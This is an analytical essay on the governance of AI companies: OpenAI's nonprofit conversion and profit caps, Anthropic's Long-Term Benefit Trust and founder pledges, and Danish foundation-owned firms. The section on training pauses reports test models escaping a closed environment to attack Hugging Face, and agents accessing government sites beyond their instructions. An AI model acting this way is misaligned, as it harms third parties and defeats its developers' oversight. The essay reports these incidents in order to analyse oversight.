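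Suppose the capped claims totalled $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid its owners $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rule but would receive $2.6 trillion under the new one. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rule but would now receive $260 billion. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under both rules if the total payout were about $1.35 trillion, the point at which 26% of the total equals the total minus $1 trillion.

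The $1 trillion total for the caps is only an assumption. Matt Levine estimated the caps at $272 billion. With that figure, the nonprofit would receive the same amount under the old and new rules if OpenAI were worth about $368 billion, less than it was already worth.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share, old rule, caps of $1 trillion | Nonprofit's share, old rule, caps of $272 billion | Nonprofit's share, new rule |
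|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $1.08 trillion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $9.73 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

These figures leave out the warrant, which would reduce the Foundation's loss in the last row. They also assume the caps would have stayed fixed. If OpenAI had raised them by 20% a year, as news outlets reported it would, $272 billion of unpaid claims would have grown to about $1.7 trillion after ten years. The nonprofit would then have done better under the old rule only if the company paid out more than about $2.3 trillion.

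The more OpenAI's current value depends on a small chance of enormous success, the more the nonprofit gave up by trading its old claim to everything above the profit caps for a 26% stake. Suppose two companies are each worth $500 billion and have capped claims totaling $1 trillion. One will certainly pay out $500 billion, so the nonprofit's old claim would be worth nothing. The other has a 5% chance of paying out $10 trillion and a 95% chance of paying out nothing, so the old claim would be worth 5% of $9 trillion, or $450 billion on average. A 26% stake would be worth $130 billion in either case.

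The exchange also changed who gains from taking risks. In the earlier example of a lab that could skip its safety tests, the nonprofit gained from skipping them, but the investor had a reason to want them because its return was capped at 100 times its investment. Everyone now holds the same kind of uncapped share.

In that example, no owner has a financial reason to prefer caution any more. The rule that directors must ignore money when deciding on safety therefore matters more than it would have under the cap.

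### Did OpenAI take charitable assets?

Mowshowitz calls the conversion potentially the largest theft in human history. He puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion, even if its new control rights are as strong as the old ones, and thinks one could plausibly argue for more than $500 billion. The Midas Project describes the exchange as humanity "voluntarily surrendering tens or hundreds of billions of dollars" that it was already entitled to.

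The higher figure, a $500 billion loss for the nonprofit, is hard to reconcile with the price investors were paying. They valued all of OpenAI, including the nonprofit's share, at $500 billion. Even if the nonprofit had owned the entire company, it would have lost $370 billion by exchanging it for a 26% stake. The loss could reach $500 billion only if OpenAI was worth far more than investors thought. Mowshowitz believes something like this, because he expects most of OpenAI's possible profits to come in futures where they exceed $1 trillion. The lower figure fits the market price, but only if the capped claims were small.

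OpenAI's main defence is that the nonprofit can now use its wealth. Taylor wrote that it has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit's old claim might have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would have paid nothing until many other people had collected their returns. The Foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand. OpenAI also says that the stake and the warrant together could make the Foundation the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success.

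A commenter on Mowshowitz's article offered another defence, that investors since 2023 had invested on the understanding that OpenAI would become a fairly normal company. If it hadn't, the commenter argued, the whole business might have been worth less than the 26% stake is now. New investors may have had that understanding, but it is a weaker reason for removing the caps on earlier investors' returns.

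Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the transaction. Bonta's agreement depended on the terms being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Both officials had access to confidential information about the caps, so their acceptance is some evidence that the terms were fair. But Jennings's announcement contained no figures from the bank's analysis, and without them outsiders cannot check how the bank valued the small chance of a very large success.

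Even Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by the terms on the nonprofit's control of the company. He wrote that if they last and OpenAI honours their spirit, they matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits. He doubts that they will last, because investors and managers will keep trying to weaken a nonprofit's control of such a valuable company.

Elon Musk made a similar charge in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He asked the court to undo the reorganisation and remove both men from their jobs, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion.

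After a trial of about three weeks, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, 18 May 2026 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Because the verdict rested on a three-year deadline for suing, the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. OpenAI kept its new structure, but the verdict did not settle whether the charity received a fair price.

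### What the Foundation has given away

The Foundation's first tax filing since the conversion values its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025. That makes it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The total consists of $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the filing.

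The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had owned its stake in OpenAI for only two months and could not easily sell unlisted shares.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving has grown a great deal in 2026. In March it made its first full-time hires and said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's work on AI resilience, or helping society withstand the risks of AI.

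A billion dollars is about 0.6% of $167 billion. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is a different type of charity. When the conversion closed, the foundation also pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience, without setting a deadline. Paying out that amount at $1 billion a year would take 25 years.

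A new charity has good reasons to spend slowly, since it needs staff who can tell good projects from bad ones. But OpenAI justified the conversion by the need for money before AGI arrives, and Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman expected that by the end of 2026 the company would have an internal system he would call AGI. On that timetable, nearly all of the money will arrive after AGI.

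Not For Private Gain also worries that the Foundation will pay for things the company would otherwise have bought. In June, for example, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appear to have contributed from company funds. Not For Private Gain raises the same concern about OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake to the federal government, since OpenAI has not said whether those shares would come from the Foundation. If the Foundation covers the company's costs, some of its giving benefits the other shareholders and leaves the company with more to spend on competing.

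### The delayed stock-market listing

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Later that month, Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026). In September he told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026).

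OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it is trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected.

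Public shareholders would own shares in a company whose board they could not choose. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Class N shares are separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, so the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still appoint the directors. Aguilar and Bracy belong to a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations that has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, to make OpenAI disclose this and other risks to investors. They also report that Bonta's office has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI.

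The danger Aguilar and Bracy describe for investors could be useful for safety. A Foundation that had sold its shares would no longer gain when the company grew, so it would be closer to a neutral supervisor than it is now, and its directors could slow the company down without reducing the money available for grants. The Foundation will have to sell shares anyway to give away large sums, and the listing will make that much easier.

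The listing would also give investors a new reason to press for weaker terms. OpenAI depends on raising tens of billions of dollars, so shareholders who can't vote out the board can still put pressure on it by refusing to buy new shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

### Who ordered the training pauses?

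OpenAI paused the training of advanced models twice in 2026, after serious failures of control. The pauses are the best chance so far to see whether the Foundation's powers affect what the company does.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain describes how OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the models' agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

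Nobody has said publicly whether the safety committee knew about any of this at the time. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was moving resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). A forthcoming model, Astra, also appeared close to a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, as defined in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes such judgments.

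OpenAI's new procedures also give employees the power to stop training. An automated system must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, according to Fortune (2026). If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the training run or test immediately. This is sensible, because a committee of part-time directors could hardly meet that quickly, but a committee could decide whether training should restart. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and there is no sign that this required the committee's approval.

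The second pause in training came in September, after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without permission. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) describes it as the second pause in three months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives its dates as 20 September to 1 October.

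During that pause, OpenAI also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

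As far as is publicly known, the company and its managers decided on both pauses. There is no public evidence that the Foundation's board or its safety committee ordered either pause or took part in the decision. They may have been involved privately, since Kolter has the right to attend the company's board meetings and receive its safety information, and the Foundation's other board members are also directors of the company.

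The committee has slowed OpenAI down on other occasions. Kolter testified at Musk's trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had delayed releases at other times, and that the company had never pushed back. This is some evidence against the view of Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

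It isn't clear from the testimony when those delays happened, how long they lasted or what the concerns were. The committee got its main powers in September 2024, so the delays may have come before the conversion. They are the clearest known case in which a scheme covered so far has slowed an AI company's work, and they resulted from the scheme's control rights rather than its profit sharing.

The committee's powers are also better suited to delaying a release than to pausing training. The agreements let it require measures "up to and including halting the release of models", but the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, before any release. The committee can review how OpenAI develops its models, and its right to approve safety actions might extend to training, but the contract that would confirm this isn't public.

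The Foundation also seems to lack the means to use its powers early. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that it employs anyone to help supervise the company, although it has hired people to make grants. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Part-time directors who depend on the company's managers for information will usually learn of a problem after the managers have decided what to do.

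The pauses also fit poorly with the profit-motive objection. OpenAI had removed its cap, was trying to raise money and was preparing to list its shares, yet it twice stopped some of its most valuable work. It had other reasons to stop, though. It had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, and it announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before AI executives were due at the White House. Each pause lasted only about two weeks, so OpenAI lost little ground.

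A longer pause would have put OpenAI at greater risk of falling behind. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September, between the two pauses, Altman told employees the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. The Foundation can stop OpenAI's models from going on sale, but it has no power over the rival labs whose agreement Altman sought.

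## Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledges to give

Anthropic has never capped its investors' returns. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. It went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

An independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors but receives no money. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth. These pledges would distribute a great deal of money without giving anyone a say in what the company builds.

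### Who chooses the directors

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put safety ahead of profit but don't have to. Anthropic created the trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of those directors. After a funding round in 2023, Anthropic gave the trust a new kind of share, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove directors.

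The trust's power to elect directors grew in stages. Under the plan described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The board now has seven seats, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of them, though one of the four needs additional approval (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. The trust has five places and four current trustees: the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance,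 not for AI safety. One of the first trustees, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

The founders helped choose the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

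### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before listing its shares, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
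| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares together, so the founders choose the three directors that the trust doesn't choose. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), they would keep that power even if they gave away 98% of their stock. The Class F share disappears after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

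Fortune reported in June that, before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust's role without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker says changing the structure would be very difficult because several parties would have to agree. The two accounts are compatible if outside investors can no longer remove the trust but the founders and employees can by acting together.

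Those insiders own a lot of stock. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, chief executive Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers are putting money before the mission, and Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. If the trust's directors tried to stop a very valuable model, the trust's survival might depend on how employees weighed safety against the value of their shares. OpenAI's employees faced a similar choice in November 2023, and most of them sided with the chief executive.

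The trust also has no clear power over individual products. Frazier found no explicit rule in the listing documents requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee has written power to halt a release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's strongest power is therefore indirect, through electing directors who would replace the chief executive.

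### What the founders and employees have promised

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January 2026, Fortune cited an estimate of about $3.7 billion for each founder, which would make the combined pledge worth about $21 billion. By November, each founder held about 240 million shares. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, and 80% of all seven holdings was worth about $112 billion. A founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion.

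The founders' pledges are public, but there is no public evidence that they are legally binding. The record of similar promises is poor. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Institute for Policy Studies, 2025) found that only 8 of the 22 deceased original American signatories had kept their promise to give away half their wealth.

Amodei wrote that employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company is matching their donations (quoted in NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*). Early employees could reportedly pledge up to half their shares, with Anthropic adding three for every one they gave. Many of these pledges are probably binding, because employees appear to have transferred the shares to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which a donor can recommend grants but can't take the money back.

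In October 2026 Anthropic itself made a commitment, putting 5% of its shares, about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If each step is measured from the last, a tenfold rise could bring the fund's stake to 15%. The plan resembles a windfall function because the share given away can grow with the company's value, but the increases are optional.

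Anthropic also owns the fund outright, so the money stays under its control until the fund gives it away. Three days after the announcement, the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

Anthropic says the fund and the earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. At the listing price, those shares are worth about $300 billion. The founders' pledges account for about 7.5% of the company and the fund for 5%, which leaves about 7.5% for employees' pledges and the matching donations.

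### Does giving away 80% weaken the incentive to win?

A founder who gives away 80 cents of every dollar keeps far less of the prize than a signatory to the windfall clause would. In the two-lab example, giving away more than 60% of the prize made skipping safety tests unprofitable.

But that example assumed the labs got nothing from the money they gave away. Suppose a founder values a donated dollar at 80 cents of personal wealth. Each extra dollar of stock is then worth 84 cents to the founder, who keeps 20 cents and gets 64 cents' worth of satisfaction from donating the other 80. The pledge removes only 16% of the reward for winning. For a founder who values a donated dollar at 20 cents, it removes 64%. So the pledge least restrains the founders who care most about their causes.

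Donations can still make a race safer if rivals value them too. But Anthropic's founders will presumably choose their own causes, including ones that executives at OpenAI or Google may not value, so Larks's warning about chief executives who direct a windfall applies here. At the November share price, winning would give each founder about $16 billion to direct, and more if the company grew.

The founders' pledges also don't bind outside investors. The founders own roughly 9% of Anthropic. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, and neither has promised to give away its gains.

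### From holding back to leading

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to release a popular chatbot before OpenAI did. This is good evidence that it once accepted a commercial loss to avoid speeding up the race. The trust did not exist yet, so the restraint came from the people running the company. The wait also delayed the race only briefly, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

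Anthropic's approach had changed by March 2024, when it announced that its Claude 3 Opus model outperformed its peers on most common tests. In 2026 it released several models in quick succession, including Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record on an index that combines many tests of AI ability.

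### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, divides models into safety levels, with higher levels requiring stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic originally pledged to pause if that protection wasn't ready in time. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The protections were ready, so it did not need to pause.

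When Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, it kept a narrower one. Time reported that the company still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to disclose more about risks and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

The remaining promise covers the easier case, because a company with a large lead can be careful and still win, as in the Armstrong race model. In a close race, which is more dangerous, Anthropic could decide that it wasn't leading.

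The trust did not prevent this change. Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the trust before approving revisions, and there is no public sign that the trustees objected. Directors chosen by the trust were not yet a majority in February, because the fourth, Narasimhan, joined only in April. They have had a majority since then, but there is no sign that they have tried to restore the pledge.

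By October, Anthropic's position was much the same. Mowshowitz interprets the listing documents to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow the most advanced AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort. In December, Jared Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on common limits, but argued that OpenAI's proposed measure was easy to game.

### Shareholders, bills and rivals

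If pressure from shareholders caused the race, Anthropic should face less of it than most companies, because its public investors can't elect any directors on their own. But it still has to meet contractual commitments that Zinner puts at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year at that rate.

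Anthropic could still afford a pause of several months. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together, these sums are about three and a half times the commitments due within the year, not counting salaries and other costs. Later bills are harder to meet without growth, so a long pause could threaten the company.

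Anthropic gives competition as a reason to keep developing AI. Its plan, as Mowshowitz describes it, is to use AI to improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. It may fear losing customers, what less careful companies would do with the technology, or both, and neither the trust nor the pledges have removed that fear.

### A loss accepted on principle

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that it will still refuse some business. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September.

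The contract at stake was worth $200 million, about one day's revenue for Anthropic by the third quarter. The larger risk was that the designation would drive away other customers who work with the government. Anthropic accepted that risk and has continued to fight the decision in court.

This is evidence against the view that Anthropic always puts profit first. But restricting how a customer could use its models didn't require the company to fall behind in research, as pausing development would.

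### Competing in order to set standards

Anthropic has long argued that a company concerned about safety should build advanced models itself. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, it said that some dangers appear only in the most capable systems, so researchers need access to those systems to study them. It also expected a leading position to give it more influence over government policy and industry practice. On this view, if Anthropic stopped, less careful companies would continue.

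There is some evidence of that influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies on dangerous capabilities within eight months of Anthropic's first one. Anthropic may be only part of the reason, since governments were asking for such policies at the same time.

Competitors can also use one another to justify weaker standards. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax some of its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge. If each company is careful only when the others are, a company that sets a high standard can't be sure that either it or its rivals will keep to that standard.

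Critics also point out that an extra competitor speeds up the race, as it does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Anthropic's AI models give OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry, whatever Anthropic intends.

Kaplan told Time that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models. In Gan's model, though, one lab slowing down alone still reduced the risk of catastrophe considerably. The model leaves out any loss of influence over safety research and standards, but it shows that slowing down can be worthwhile even when rivals don't follow.

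### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The next month, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged safety-minded employees to quit the leading labs.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed there although he puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. He considers current models low-risk, according to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Someone with both beliefs could reasonably think that the important safety work lies ahead and that the people doing it need access to the most advanced models.

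Whether leaving helps depends on how many people go and who replaces them. One safety researcher's departure probably won't slow a company with more than 2,500 employees, and may make its models less safe. A large group could have much more effect, as OpenAI's staff showed when their threat to leave helped bring back Altman. At Anthropic, those who quit would probably also lose their vote on changes to the trust, because Class E shares are for employees, and the colleagues who stayed would decide.

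## Companies owned by charitable foundations outside AI

Charities have controlled AI companies for only about a decade, but in northern Europe they have controlled brewers, drug makers and engineering firms for generations. If charitable ownership makes companies compete less fiercely, the effect should be visible in those older firms.

### How an industrial foundation works

An industrial foundation is a charity that owns a business. A founder usually creates one by giving it shares in the company, and can't take them back. According to *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018), most foundations aim both to preserve and develop the company and to support causes such as research or education with its dividends. The foundation has no shareholders, and its board usually chooses its own new members.

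The foundation helps choose the company's directors and typically wants a say in its strategy and the choice of chief executive. In Denmark, a government agency checks that foundations obey the law and their charters. It can replace a foundation's board, though it rarely does, and it has no power over business decisions. When Thomsen wrote, foundations controlled the three largest Danish companies, Novo Nordisk, the shipping group Maersk and the brewer Carlsberg. Foundation-owned companies provided about 5% of Danish jobs but did half of the country's research and development.

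Many foundations hold shares with extra votes. If a foundation's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, it keeps a majority of the votes until its stake falls to about 9%. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns over 25% of Novo Nordisk and controls over 70% of the votes, according to Parameter. At the German engineering company Bosch, a charity owns nearly all the shares but can't vote them, and a separate body has a strong position on the supervisory board. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, has votes but receives no dividends.

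Foundation-owned companies are rare in the United States because a 1969 law heavily taxes private foundations that hold more than 20% of a company. Congress worried, among other things, that a foundation's managers would become so absorbed in the business, or "in meeting competition", that they would neglect their charitable work. The law scholars Eldar and Ørberg point out in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* that other kinds of nonprofit face few such limits. That is why OpenAI's nonprofit was able to control a company.

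### Slower growth and less debt

Thomsen compared foundation-owned companies with others among the 300 largest Danish non-financial firms from 1982 to 1992 and found no significant difference in their returns. Economists had reason to expect foundations to be poor owners, because their board members don't get richer when the company does well, and no outsider can take over a badly run company against the foundation's wishes.

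Two later studies covered many more companies. *The Performance of Danish Foundation-Owned Companies* (Børsting, Kühn and colleagues, 2014), a working paper, used about 14,800 sets of annual accounts from 2000 to 2012, 6.8% of them from foundation-owned companies. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012.

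| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of assets | 1.9% | 3.0% | Børsting and colleagues |
| Sales growth per year | 4.8% | 6.7% | Børsting and colleagues |
| Debt for each krone of owners' capital | 1.7 | 2.9 | Børsting and colleagues |
| Owners' capital as a share of assets | 52% | 42% | Thomsen and colleagues |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% | Thomsen and colleagues |

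The profit figures understate how well foundation-owned companies perform, because they compare companies of very different sizes. Large foundation-owned companies earned more than other large companies, while small ones earned less than other small companies. Foundation-owned companies also had steadier earnings, and Børsting and colleagues found no difference in risk-adjusted returns.

Over ten years, a company growing at 4.8% a year increases its sales by 60%, while one growing at 6.7% increases them by 91%. Thomsen suggests that foundations avoid takeovers and heavy borrowing because they want to keep control. If so, foundation-owned companies grow more slowly because they have less money to expand with, and they may want to beat their rivals just as much.

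Foundations aren't especially forgiving owners. Thomsen and colleagues found that managers generally left foundation-owned companies less often than other companies. But a loss-making year increased departures more at foundation-owned companies than at others, particularly family firms. Among large companies, this difference was not significant.

### How much does the owner matter?

Founders choose which companies to give to foundations, so those companies may have differed from other companies beforehand. This is clearest in the survival figures, because founders often create the foundation about 30 years after starting the company, and companies that fail before then never become foundation-owned.

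Thomsen and colleagues partly correct for this by counting only companies that reached age 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had gone, compared with 80% of the others. But those figures include companies that merged or were sold, and a foundation can refuse to merge or sell its company. Founders may also prefer foundation ownership for companies that are already stable.

A better test is to follow companies that change owners. Thomsen's review describes an unfinished study by Kuhn and Thomsen, which compared Danish companies that moved to foundation ownership with similar companies that didn't and found no significant effect on performance. This suggests foundation ownership neither ruins a company nor makes it more profitable. The study doesn't show whether foundations cause companies to borrow less, though that seems likely because foundations want to keep control.

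Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) later disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to fund the project behind the 2018 study. Some German evidence is less favourable. Share prices rose when foundations announced they were reducing their stakes in listed companies, but didn't fall significantly when foundations increased them.

Researchers also disagree about whether foundation-owned companies behave more responsibly. A study of 28 countries found that their environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores were 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than those of conventional companies, according to IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*. Eldar and Ørberg doubt that IKEA and Carlsberg have stricter environmental or labour standards than Target and Heineken. They think companies like IKEA and Carlsberg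 maximise their cash flow much as their competitors do, and the charity does good by spending the dividends. Even a high ESG score wouldn't show that a company was willing to let a rival get ahead.

### Novo Nordisk against Eli Lilly

Novo Nordisk makes Ozempic and Wegovy, which are GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity. In the 1990s and 2000s, the company was losing diabetes customers to competitors and considered several mergers. Eldar and Ørberg write that its foundation refused to give up control unless a sale would clearly leave the foundation much better off. The company kept working on GLP-1 drugs after others, including Roche and Eli Lilly, had abandoned similar projects because of side effects.

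The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, made the opposite choice. It struggled to meet both its drug company's need for investment and its own need for steady income. In 1995 it sold its remaining shares in the company to Glaxo, a competing drug company, and spread its money across many investments.

Novo's gamble made it Europe's most valuable company in 2024, but Lilly then overtook it in obesity drugs. By October 2025 Novo's shares had fallen more than 40% that year. The company had also replaced its chief executive with Mike Doustdar, who announced plans in September to cut about 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs.

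The foundation also wanted to change the board. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had run Novo from 2000 to 2016 and joined the company's board in May 2025, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* (2025). The other directors proposed adding a few people with new skills and otherwise maintaining continuity, but the foundation wanted a much bigger change. In a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the board said it had called a shareholders' meeting after considering that the foundation held a majority of the votes.

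Seven directors left, including the chair, Helge Lund. Fortune (2025) described the dispute as being about the pace of change, and Parameter reports that the foundation thought the old board had been too slow to respond to Lilly. At the meeting in November, shareholders elected Sørensen chair of the company, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*. He also remained chair of the foundation.

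In the weeks before that meeting, Novo also tried to buy Metsera, an American company developing obesity drugs. Pfizer had already agreed to pay $4.9 billion for it, plus more if the drugs succeeded. Novo offered $6.5 billion up front, and the two companies bid the total up to about $10 billion before Pfizer won. American officials had raised concerns about Novo's proposal to pay much of the money for non-voting shares before competition authorities reviewed the deal.

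### Did the foundation soften the competition?

In 2025, the foundation used its control rights to make the company compete harder. Its complaint was that Novo had been too slow.

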